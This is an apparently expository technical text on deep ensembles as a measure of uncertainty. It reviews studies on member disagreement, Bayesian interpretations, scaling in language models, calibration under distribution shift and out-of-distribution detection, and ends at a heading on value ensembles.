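A large network can fit the same training data in many ways. If networks trained from different seeds make different predictions for a new input, their disagreement shows that the data did not determine the answer. But members can also agree on a wrong answer, as they did when they classified the letter I as a 1. How well disagreement measures uncertainty depends on which differences between members remain after training.

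### Different runs and different predictions

Researchers often picture training as a descent over a loss landscape, where each point is one setting of all the weights and its height is the training loss. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested whether networks trained from different seeds end up in different low-loss regions and also make different predictions.

Two networks can have different weights and still make the same predictions, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing the output. Fort and colleagues therefore compared both weights and predictions. They compared weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and predictions by the fraction of test images to which two networks assigned different classes.

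"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compares the weights and predictions of networks trained on CIFAR-10, using three convolutional architectures with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Copies saved at different stages of one run had similar weights and predictions. Networks with the same architecture but different seeds had nearly perpendicular weights and disagreed on many more images, even though their accuracies were similar.

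Earlier work had shown that a straight line between two trained solutions crosses a region of high loss, but that a curved path of low loss connects them. Fort and colleagues found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along such a path while the predictions changed. Two networks can therefore have the same loss and still compute different functions.

Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the data order separately and found that both produced disagreement, but the starting weights produced more. The same seems to hold for language models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that varying the data order as well as the starting weights raised disagreement by only about 4%.

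Even independently trained networks don't make independent errors. Suppose two networks are each 90% accurate on ten classes, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one is right, or when both are wrong in different ways:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{8}{9} \approx 0.189$$

Fort and colleagues derived this ceiling on disagreement for any accuracy and number of classes. Their networks disagreed less than the ceiling allows, so using different seeds removes only part of the overlap between the members' errors.

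### Methods that stay near one solution

Many approximate Bayesian methods train one network and then vary its weights. Fort and colleagues compared four ways of doing this: moving the weights in random directions, applying dropout, drawing each weight from a Gaussian fitted to its recent values during training, and drawing all the weights from a Gaussian restricted to the main directions in which they had recently moved.

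In all four cases, the predictions stayed close to those of the original network. Larger changes to the weights made the predictions more varied but reduced accuracy. Independent training runs gave a better balance of variety and accuracy, and their advantage grew with harder datasets and more powerful networks.

The difference was also clear on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues took five networks from each method, all trained on CIFAR-10, and measured their disagreement on photographs of house numbers. They used the same measure as the 2017 paper, the sum of each network's divergence from the average prediction.

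| Source of the five networks | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Independent seeds | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different stages of one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with five main directions | 0.087 |
| Separate Gaussian for each weight | 0.034 |

If one network is overconfident on an input, averaging it with near-copies will not help. Sampling around each of several independent solutions did improve on a plain ensemble, so small variations were useful as a supplement. These results are for particular approximations and do not show that an exact Bayesian posterior would lack variety.

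Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how quickly shared training reduces variety. They trained a small language model part of the way, made copies, and finished training each copy with the remaining data in a different order. If $b$ is the amount of shared training and $T$ the total, the fraction of disagreement lost relative to independent runs was approximately

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

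Networks that share the first half of training lose about 63% of their disagreement. By the same formula, sharing only the first 2.5% loses about 17%. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on early training. LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices while leaving the original weights fixed, also reduced disagreement. Pairs of models trained with LoRA from a late checkpoint had a quarter to half as much disagreement as pairs in which all the weights continued to train.

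### Ensembles as approximate Bayesian averages

The variety among independent solutions suggests a Bayesian interpretation, in which an ensemble might use a few good weight settings to approximate the average over all plausible ones. Jain and Bates associate this view with a 2020 paper by Wilson and Izmailov, and describe the members as high-quality samples from different parts of the posterior.

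Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, set out the assumptions this requires for regression. The outcome must follow a Gaussian whose mean and variance the network can represent. The weights need a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which corresponds to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss. Minimising the combined loss then leads each network to a local peak of the posterior. The last step replaces the whole posterior with $M$ equal spikes at the peaks $\hat\theta_1,\dots,\hat\theta_M$:

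$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta(\theta-\hat\theta_m)$$

Here $\delta$ puts all the probability on one weight setting. Substituting this into the Bayesian integral gives the equal-weight mixture from the 2017 method.

Giving every network in the ensemble equal weight is hard to justify. Suppose the posterior has two narrow peaks, one with 90% of the probability and a prediction of 0, the other with 10% and a prediction of 1. The correct average is 0.1. If random starts reach the two peaks equally often, a large ensemble will predict about 0.5. The ensemble weights each solution by how often training reaches it, which need not match the solution's posterior probability. Wild and colleagues (2023) formally studied the connection between deep ensembles and Bayesian inference by treating training as changing a probability distribution over the network's parameters.

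The spikes also have no width, although many nearby weight settings may fit the data almost as well. Hoffmann and Elster replace each spike with a Gaussian, but only for the last layer, to keep the calculation simple. This adds a positive term to the epistemic variance, which would otherwise be too small, but it cannot add a peak that none of the training runs reached.

Anchored ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg credit to Pearce and colleagues (2020), build the prior into training. The penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_m^0\|^2$ pulls each member toward its own random anchor $\theta_m^0$, drawn from the prior. Weights that the data don't inform stay near their anchors, so the members continue to differ in those weights by about as much as draws from the prior do. The resulting uncertainty estimates are therefore reasonable only to the extent that the prior is.

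### Starting functions in very wide networks

The members of an ordinary deep ensemble can also keep some of the differences in their random starting weights. Consider the linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with one training example, whose input is $(1,0)$ and whose label is 3. Training moves $w_1$ to 3 but never changes $w_2$, because the example has $x_2=0$. For the new input $(1,1)$, each member predicts 3 plus its own starting value of $w_2$.

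If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance of these predictions is $\alpha^2$. It is 0.01 when $\alpha=0.1$ and 1 when $\alpha=1$, although the data are identical. Changing the label from 3 to 300 would not affect it either. Young gives a general formula for this leftover variance:

$$\alpha^2\|P_N x_\star\|^2$$

where $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the new input that lies outside the directions covered by the training inputs. The formula captures where data are missing, but a training setting determines its scale. Young therefore concludes that the disagreement can be far above or far below the real epistemic uncertainty.

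Very wide networks behave similarly. Under the conditions of neural tangent kernel theory, training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to fitting a linear model with fixed features. Let $f_m^0$ be member $m$'s starting function, $X$ the training inputs and $y$ their labels. After complete training on the squared error, the member computes

$$f_m(x)=f_m^0(x)+k(x,X)K^{-1}\big(y-f_m^0(X)\big)$$

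The kernel $k$ measures how strongly training on one input changes the prediction for another, and $K$ contains its values for all pairs of training inputs. At infinite width, all members have the same kernel. If $g=f_i^0-f_j^0$ is the difference between two starting functions, the trained members differ by

$$f_i(x)-f_j(x)=g(x)-k(x,X)K^{-1}g(X)$$

The labels cancel in the difference, which is zero on the training inputs and elsewhere equals the part of $g$ that remains after the kernel correction.

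Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, states that infinitely wide members converge to the same function whatever their starting weights. The equation shows that this requires a further condition, such as starting functions that are all zero. With ordinary random starting functions, some disagreement remains even when members share a kernel.

For a linear model with noiseless data, the leftover differences can have an exact Bayesian meaning. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior and training fits the data exactly, the trained weights are samples from the posterior. Random prior functions use the same idea to guide exploration in reinforcement learning. In an ordinary deep ensemble, however, practitioners choose the scale of the starting weights to make training work well, and that scale may have nothing to do with their beliefs about the problem.

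### The frequentist account

Jain and Bates instead ask how much the trained model would change if someone collected a new dataset. They prove that, for a correctly specified model with uniquely determined parameters, the Bayesian mutual information eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The estimate from their reweighting method, described earlier, approaches the same value without computing a posterior.

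The large contribution of the seeds in their experiments suggests that real networks fall outside the theorem's conditions. If the data determined the parameters uniquely and training always found them, every seed would produce the same network, and the seeds would contribute nothing. The argument that deep ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty therefore rests more on the experiments than on the proof.

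Jain and Bates suggest that training more members may reduce prediction uncertainty more effectively than collecting more data. More members average out the effects of particular seeds, but they can't remove an error that every seed produces.

### Errors shared by all members

For regression, a short calculation separates these errors from disagreement. Let $t$ be the true value and $\mu_*$ the average of the members' predictions. Then

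$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-t)^2}_{\text{average member error}}=\underbrace{(\mu_*-t)^2}_{\text{shared error}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

If the true value is 10 and three members predict 6.9, 7.0 and 7.1, the average squared error is 9.007. Disagreement accounts for 0.007 of it, less than 0.1%. The remaining 9 is the squared error of the mean prediction, which can't be calculated from the predictions alone.

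Shared errors can come from the data. If every photograph of a cow in the training set has grass in the background, every member may learn to rely on the grass, and they would then confidently agree that a photograph of an empty field shows a cow. The architecture and the training procedure can also push every member towards the same answer.

An ensemble can miss epistemic uncertainty even when no member has made a mistake. In the earlier hidden-bit example, the best prediction at $x=1$ is 50/50. If every member gives it, their disagreement is zero, and the entropy split wrongly classifies all the uncertainty as aleatoric. Young proves that this happens when training has one best solution and every member finds it, as can occur with models trained across many related problems. In his experiments, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed constant.

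Architecture can affect how much networks from different seeds disagree. One example is graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules or road maps. The common message-passing type repeatedly combines information from neighbouring points. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found that ensemble members from different seeds made very similar predictions. They link this to the way message passing smooths out differences between neighbours.

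One test was to predict traffic speeds on unmeasured parts of a road network. It included a baseline that predicts the same Gaussian for every location.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Same Gaussian everywhere | 1.37 |
| One graph network | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 |

The ensemble predicted the speeds more accurately than the baseline but scored much worse because it was overconfident. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere, while the uncertainty of the Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that works directly with distributions over functions, correctly rose away from the measured locations.

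This was the worst result among the eight datasets. On the others, the ensembles usually did slightly better than single networks. For classification, Vieira and colleagues report that the ensembles raised the likelihood of the correct labels by less than 1%, compared with roughly 20% in well-known computer vision experiments. Using ten members instead of five made almost no difference. The findings apply to message-passing networks, not all graph models, but they show that the variety Fort and colleagues found in image classifiers does not necessarily extend to other architectures.

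### Extrapolation with ReLU networks

Architecture also controls how members behave far from the data. The output of a ReLU network with a single input eventually becomes a straight line in each direction. For example, ignoring intercepts, three members might predict $0.5x$, $0.8x$ and $1.1x$ for large $x$.

In regression, these lines are the predictions. The variance of the slopes is 0.06, so the variance of the predictions is $0.06x^2$, and their standard deviation grows in proportion to $x$. In classification with two classes, the lines are the logits for class A relative to class B. Each member's probability for class A is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is its logit.

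| Input $x$ | Standard deviation of the lines | Ensemble's probability of class A | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 68.8% | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 90.0% | 0.021 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 99.8% | 0.002 |
| 100 | 24.5 | over 99.99% | below 0.001 |

At $x=10$, the members' logits are 5, 8 and 11, and their probabilities are 99.3%, 99.97% and 99.998%. The logits differ more than they did at $x=1$, but the softmax maps them all to probabilities near 1. As $x$ grows, mutual information rises at first and then falls towards zero, so by this measure the ensemble is less uncertain at $x=100$ than at $x=1$.

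The result changes if the members' slopes have different signs. With slopes of $-0.5$, 0.8 and 1.1, one member's probability for class A approaches 0 and the other two members' probabilities approach 1, so the ensemble's average approaches two thirds. Far enough from the data, the average depends only on how many members predict each class. The ensemble's prediction can remain uncertain there if its members extrapolate to different classes, but ordinary training does not require this.

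Ulmer and Cinà, in *Know Your Limits* (2021), extended Hein and colleagues' analysis of single ReLU classifiers to common uncertainty measures, including those computed from several networks. They attribute the failure of these measures far from the training data to the same combination of linear extrapolation and a softmax that flattens out for large logits.

An earlier experiment found this behaviour in medical data. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from 588 features of patients' records. They multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this for 100 features. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted record gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent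 to guessing.

For most methods, including the deep ensemble, detection scores fell as the corruption became more extreme and ended well below 0.5. Anchored ensembles were one of the few exceptions. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the anchors may keep members from converging to the same solution. Anchoring seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat on the original task, where the area under the curve on one of the two datasets was 0.837, compared with 0.847 for the ordinary ensemble. When the unfamiliar records came from real patient groups left out of training, every method, including anchored ensembles, failed on nearly all the groups.

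The growing spread in regression is a useful warning, but its size can be wrong. If the true function is $y=x^3$, the error of a straight line grows roughly with the cube of the distance from the training data. The standard deviation of several lines grows only in proportion to that distance, because the lines differ in slope but are all straight.

### Disagreement in larger models

Larger networks usually predict better, but the members of an ensemble of them may disagree less. Kirsch first demonstrates this with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Averaging $K$ independent networks divides the variance due to their seeds by $K$, so two averages of 12 networks each differ much less than two single networks do. When Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers into increasingly large sub-ensembles, the mutual information, which measures disagreement between the groups, fell and became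 slightly worse at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like an ensemble internally by averaging over many units, and calls this implicit ensembling. He trained ten-member ensembles of simple networks on handwritten digits, using progressively wider hidden layers. Accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, fell on both digits and images of clothing. A fixed threshold for "high disagreement" would therefore catch fewer unfamiliar inputs as the networks grew. The ranking of inputs did not get worse, however, and mutual information separated digits from clothing slightly better in the wider networks.

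Kirsch looked for hidden variety in one wide network by extracting ten smaller networks from it, each with a different subset of its weights. Together they had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained wide networks. But the procedure chose the subsets to be as different as possible, so some of this variety may come from the selection. Kirsch acknowledges that the result is consistent with implicit ensembling but does not prove it.

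Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether disagreement also shrinks with size in language models. They compared 72 groups of public models, some differing only in their seeds and others also in their training recipes, and trained a family of small models themselves. They measured disagreement by how much the loss fell when they averaged the members' log-probabilities. In the public model families, disagreement was roughly proportional to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between 0.118 and 0.200. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces disagreement by about 24% to 37%.

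This confirms the decline, but it does not follow that disagreement becomes less informative. The models' shared error also falls with size, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that it falls faster. In one family, the exponents were 0.162 for disagreement and 0.240 for shared error. Suppose disagreement initially accounts for 20% of the avoidable loss. After a tenfold increase in size, it would account for

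$$\frac{0.20\times10^{-0.162}}{0.20\times10^{-0.162}+0.80\times10^{-0.240}}\approx 23\%$$

So disagreement can shrink in absolute terms while accounting for a growing share of the models' error. That share grows slowly, and most of the error in this example is still common to all of them.

The estimate also depends on the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text and which no model could avoid. Nobody knows its exact value, and some plausible values make the increase small. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues checked the result by using a fixed reference model in place of the unknown truth, and again found that the share captured by disagreement generally rose with size. In two of the five families, however, the reference was a larger model from the same family, so the check could not detect mistakes that the reference shared with the members.

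## Tests on shifted and unknown images

The 2017 paper tested its ensembles on a few kinds of unfamiliar image, such as letters given to a digit classifier. Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, in which deep ensembles did best on most measures. Other researchers then asked whether the benefit came from having several networks or just from a better model.

### The 2019 benchmark

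Ovadia and colleagues compared seven ways of producing class probabilities: a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, dropout on the final layer only, variational inference on the final layer only, and an ensemble of ten networks. They used a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. Variational inference over the whole network was too difficult to get working on ImageNet, so the ImageNet results cover the other six methods.

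The shifted images came from applying 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. For unknown images, the networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on photographs of house numbers.

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption became stronger. The ensembles had the highest accuracy on corrupted images. All the methods had similarly low calibration errors under light corruption, but the ensembles had lower errors than the other methods under stronger corruption. The table summarises the results over all types and strengths of corruption.

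| Method | CIFAR-10: median Brier score | CIFAR-10: calibration error, median / upper quartile | ImageNet: median Brier score | ImageNet: calibration error, median / upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.043 / 0.109 |
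| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 / 0.187 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.032 / 0.053 |

These Brier scores are not divided by the number of classes, so they can range from 0 to 2. On ImageNet, dropout was better calibrated than the single network but had a worse Brier score. The ensemble had better calibration and a better Brier score than either.

Temperature scaling helped less on corrupted images than on clean ones, because the temperature that suited clean images did not suit corrupted ones. Suppose a two-class network gives a probability of 0.98 on clean images but is right only 88% of the time. A temperature of 2 lowers the probability to 0.88, which matches the network's accuracy. A blurred image that produces the same logits also gets 0.88, even if the network is right on only 60% of such images. When the researchers randomly replaced some of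 the input features in a dataset of online advertisements, temperature scaling gave a worse median Brier score (0.391) than no correction (0.385).

On unknown images of house numbers, however, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy, although the ensembles' entropy was also high. High entropy is desirable on unknown images, but a temperature above 1 also spreads out the predictions for familiar images, so high entropy on unknown images does not by itself show that a method can tell the two apart.

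Ovadia and colleagues also tried ensembles of up to 50 networks. Larger ensembles did better, but five members gave most of the gain. An ensemble's computation and storage grow in proportion to the number of members, whereas Monte Carlo dropout adds only computation.

The ranking of methods changed on rotated and shifted MNIST digits. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. It also made fewer high-confidence errors. Since ensembles did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the researchers warn that a ranking on MNIST may not hold for other datasets.

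The researchers found similar advantages for ensembles outside image classification, with some exceptions. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once they had replaced more than about 60% of the categorical features. They also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and then mixed in sequences from 60 unknown classes. Ensembles did best again, but even their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right less than 65% of the time.

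### How averaging changes confidence

Part of the calibration benefit follows from arithmetic. For any input, the largest probability in the averaged prediction cannot exceed the average of the members' largest probabilities:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_{m,k}$$

An ensemble's confidence equals the average confidence of its members if they share a top class, and is lower otherwise. Averaging their predictions also usually raises accuracy. Suppose each member has an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 75%. If averaging brings both figures to 80%, the ensemble is calibrated overall, although no member is.

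The same change would make an ensemble of calibrated members underconfident. If the members' confidence and accuracy are both 75%, and averaging lowers confidence to 70% and raises accuracy to 80%, the ensemble is underconfident by ten percentage points. Gillis and Trappenberg give a related caution in their survey, citing Rahaman and Thiery (2021), who showed that the apparent advantage of ensembles narrows once the members are properly calibrated. An ensemble of image models that are already underconfident, such as ConvNeXt, may need a temperature below 1, fitted after averaging, to raise its confidence.

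### One larger network with the same accuracy

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of ten networks outperforms a single network only because it has ten times as many weights. They trained single networks with twice as many filters, the pattern detectors in each convolutional layer. This roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each layer has twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the original ones, so the researchers concluded that size alone did not explain the ensemble's advantage.

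Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether an ensemble does better on shifted images than a single network that performs equally well on ordinary ones. They trained five copies each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and of three on ImageNet, and formed ensembles of four or five copies. They also used more than 200 existing models.

The study's shifted test sets included corrupted images, but it gave priority to real photographs. CIFAR10.1 and ImageNetV2 contain new images collected by the same procedures as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CINIC-10 has the classes of CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet. All the test sets kept the training classes, so the study does not test whether ensembles can detect images from unknown classes.

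Earlier work had found that a single network's accuracy on ordinary images largely predicts its accuracy on shifted images. On a graph with shifted accuracy on the vertical axis and ordinary accuracy on the horizontal, the networks lie close to a line. A model above the line has effective robustness, meaning it does better on shifted images than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

The ensembles were more accurate than their members, but the line relating accuracy on ordinary images to accuracy on shifted images was the same for ensembles and single networks. This was also true of ensembles that combined different architectures. Abe and colleagues also found no clear advantage for ensembles in negative log-likelihood or the Brier score after accounting for performance on ordinary images.

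The 2022 results challenge the ensemble's advantage in accuracy more strongly than its advantage in calibration, which was one of the main findings of the 2019 benchmark. On ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the fitted line accounted for more than 99% of the variation between models in accuracy, but only about 10% in calibration, measured by a variant of expected calibration error that squares the gaps. With the usual calibration error, ensembles did somewhat better than expected on CIFAR10.1, though not clearly so on the other datasets.

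In the 2019 test, doubling the width of single networks did not make them perform as well as an ensemble. The test included only one increase in size, much smaller than the ensemble's tenfold increase, so a better-designed large network might still do as well. The 2022 study suggests that a single network can match an ensemble on shifted images if it matches the ensemble on ordinary ones.

Abe and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a network may be difficult or require a lot of computation, but still describe ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model. Gillis and Trappenberg summarise the study as finding that much of the benefit is available with less computation, but the study's main comparisons matched performance rather than computation.

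### Disagreement on shifted images

Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between members gives a warning of its own when images change. They used two measures of disagreement. One was the mutual information described earlier. The other was the variance of the members' probabilities, which fits into a similar decomposition:

$$\underbrace{1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2}_{\text{ensemble uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\Big(1-\sum_k p_{m,k}^2\Big)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k})}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

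For example, if two members give 90/10 and 70/30, their average is 80/20. The ensemble's uncertainty is 0.32, of which 0.30 is the members' average uncertainty and 0.02 is their disagreement.

As in earlier studies, disagreement was higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same whether the images were ordinary or shifted. The remaining differences were usually a few percent or not statistically significant, though they were occasionally larger on artificially corrupted images.

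This means that disagreement rose because the individual members were less certain, not because they had begun to differ in some new way. Measuring disagreement would add little information about whether an image was shifted beyond what the members' average uncertainty already provides. For comparison, when Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to a small artificial regression problem, the epistemic variance of the process was much higher away from the data, even among inputs with equal noise. They therefore advise caution in treating an ensemble's disagreement as a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty.

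Disagreement is also directly connected to accuracy, because the variance of the members' predictions on each image is exactly the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score, as with squared error in regression. The researchers used this to compare an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR10.1. For each image, they measured how much each model improved on a single ResNet-18. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1, so the wider network helped on mostly the same images as the ensemble.

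Some correlation between the two models' improvements is inevitable, because both have the most room to improve on images that the original network got badly wrong. The researchers therefore ran the same comparison between two similarly accurate ensembles, and between two similarly accurate single networks. The improvements from an ensemble and a larger network were about as similar as those from two ensembles or two single networks.

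### Training members to disagree

If averaging helps because members differ, training them to differ more might help further. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this idea on 574 ensembles. One of their four methods used the loss

$$L = \text{average member loss} + \gamma G,$$

where $G$ is the average member loss minus the loss of the averaged prediction. $G$ is zero when the members agree completely and grows as they diverge. Ordinary training has $\gamma=0$. A negative $\gamma$ rewards disagreement, and a positive one penalises it.

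Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks had an accuracy of 71.5% with ordinary training, 71.1% with $\gamma=-0.5$ and 70.2% with $\gamma=-0.9$. Penalising disagreement left 74% of the ensembles of large networks as good as before or better.

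Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the members are already right. Suppose four members all give the correct class a probability of 0.99. They can disagree more only if at least one lowers that probability. If one lowers it to 0.69, the average falls to 0.915 and the ensemble's loss rises from 0.010 to 0.089. Large networks make many confident and correct predictions, so more disagreement can raise the ensemble's loss on many inputs. Small networks make more mistakes, which the other members can correct.

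Ideally, the extra disagreement would appear only on images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but a training method cannot identify those images in advance. An ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images with the highest disagreement.

The problem occurs only when predictions have a limit. A probability cannot exceed 1, so when the correct prediction is close to 1, members cannot err on both sides of it. In regression, one member can predict too high and another too low, and their errors cancel. Large regression ensembles benefited from added disagreement in the 2023 experiments. The harm to image classifiers therefore does not imply similar harm to networks that predict rewards or values in reinforcement learning.

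Combining different architectures makes an ensemble's members disagree more without making them worse. Across more than 1,000 ensembles, those with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with a single architecture when the members were equally good. Using stronger members helped much more, even though stronger networks disagreed less. The ensembles with the best predictions therefore had low disagreement. These experiments measured the quality of predictions for known classes and did not test whether extra disagreement helps to detect unknown ones.

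### Detecting unknown images

To test detection directly, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five copies of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on ImageNet from different seeds. The networks' accuracies ranged from 74.3% to 74.5%. The researchers then gave them images from other datasets, including iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs.

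A detector scores each image and accepts it as familiar if the score is above a threshold. The researchers set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images and measured the percentage of unknown images it also accepted. The table gives the percentage of iNaturalist images accepted, and lower is better.

| Detector's score | Best and worst of five networks | Average network | Ensemble of four |
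|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 55.7–61.0% | 58.4% | 53.4% |
| Energy (computed from all the logits) | 52.9–60.9% | 55.3% | 49.2% |
| GradNorm (size of the loss gradients) | 66.9–77.1% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| Mahalanobis (distance between internal features) | 88.4–93.3% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| RankFeat (removes the dominant part of the features) | 46.6–84.7% | 63.1% | 40.9% |

The seed made a large difference, especially for RankFeat. With one network, RankFeat accepted far fewer unknown images than the energy score, and with another it accepted far more. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet did not predict this difference. A study that trained only one network could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which detector is better.

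The ensembles did better than the average single network with every detector in the table. They also gave more consistent results, partly because the researchers drew each ensemble of four from the same five networks, so any two ensembles shared at least three members. Even the best ensemble in the table accepted about two in five unknown images.

Fang and colleagues averaged the members' logits or features before passing them to an ordinary detector. The benefit came from a more stable average prediction or representation. These results do not show that disagreement detects unknown images, because averaging hides disagreement. For example, two members with opposite logits have the same average as two with zero logits.

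They also compared an ensemble of three DenseNet-121 networks, which have 24 million weights in total, to a single ResNet-50, which has nearly 26 million. On iNaturalist, a detector using the highest softmax probability accepted 53.6% of images with the ensemble and 56.9% with the single network. With GradNorm, however, the single network generally did better. Unlike the 2022 study, this comparison roughly matches the number of weights, but the architectures differ, so it does not isolate the effect of having several members.

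The benefit extended beyond convolutional networks. Fang and colleagues also trained three copies of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. On iNaturalist, pairs of these models lowered the acceptance rate from 46.7% to 42.7% with the highest softmax probability, and from 59.3% to 49.0% with the energy score.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

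The networks in the 2019 benchmark are now old, but *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) also found deep ensembles among the strongest methods on corrupted images. It compares them with alternatives that need fewer computing resources, using ImageNet images at five levels of corruption. The table gives the percentage of images that each method classified correctly.

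| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 73.1 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 49.5 | 36.0 | 57.1 |
| LoRA ensemble | 70.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 53.3 |
| Packed ensemble | 68.1 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 41.2 | 28.8 | 50.2 |

The members of a LoRA ensemble differ only in their small additional matrices. A packed ensemble fits several smaller networks inside one. Both save computation or storage but were less accurate than the deep ensemble at every level.

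Hydra Ensembles, the method proposed in the 2025 paper, came much closer to the deep ensemble. It builds an ensemble by removing some of a transformer's attention heads, the parts that combine information from different areas of the image. Its average accuracy was 56.5%, slightly below the deep ensemble's, but it did better at the two strongest corruption levels, with 49.6% and 36.8%. The two methods had very similar Brier scores. If other researchers can reproduce this result, full independence between members may matter less for corrupted images than the earlier studies suggested.

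Sharing weights can also remove most of the variety among an ensemble's members. In BatchEnsemble, all members use the same large weight matrices, and each multiplies them by its own small adjustment. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) found that its members made nearly identical predictions and were poor at detecting unknown inputs.

Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, but they describe single networks that compete with them. One is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, which constrains a network so that inputs far from the training data have internal representations far from those of the training data. The last layer can then assign these inputs more uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg report that this method matches a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unknown inputs, with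 close to the computation of one network. They also cite evidence that methods of this kind are sensitive to the choice of architecture and training procedure.

Compute is a greater obstacle with large pretrained vision models. Most practitioners download such a model and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that fine-tuning or running several of these models can take a prohibitive amount of compute, so deep ensembles are often limited to moderate-sized networks trained from scratch. It proposes pairing a large model with a smaller "sidekick" instead.

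Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model also departs from the original method, because the members no longer start from different random weights. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that shared training reduced disagreement between language models. If vision models behave similarly, five fine-tuned copies would need nearly five times as much computation to run as one but would vary much less than five networks trained from scratch.

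## Value ensembles for exploration

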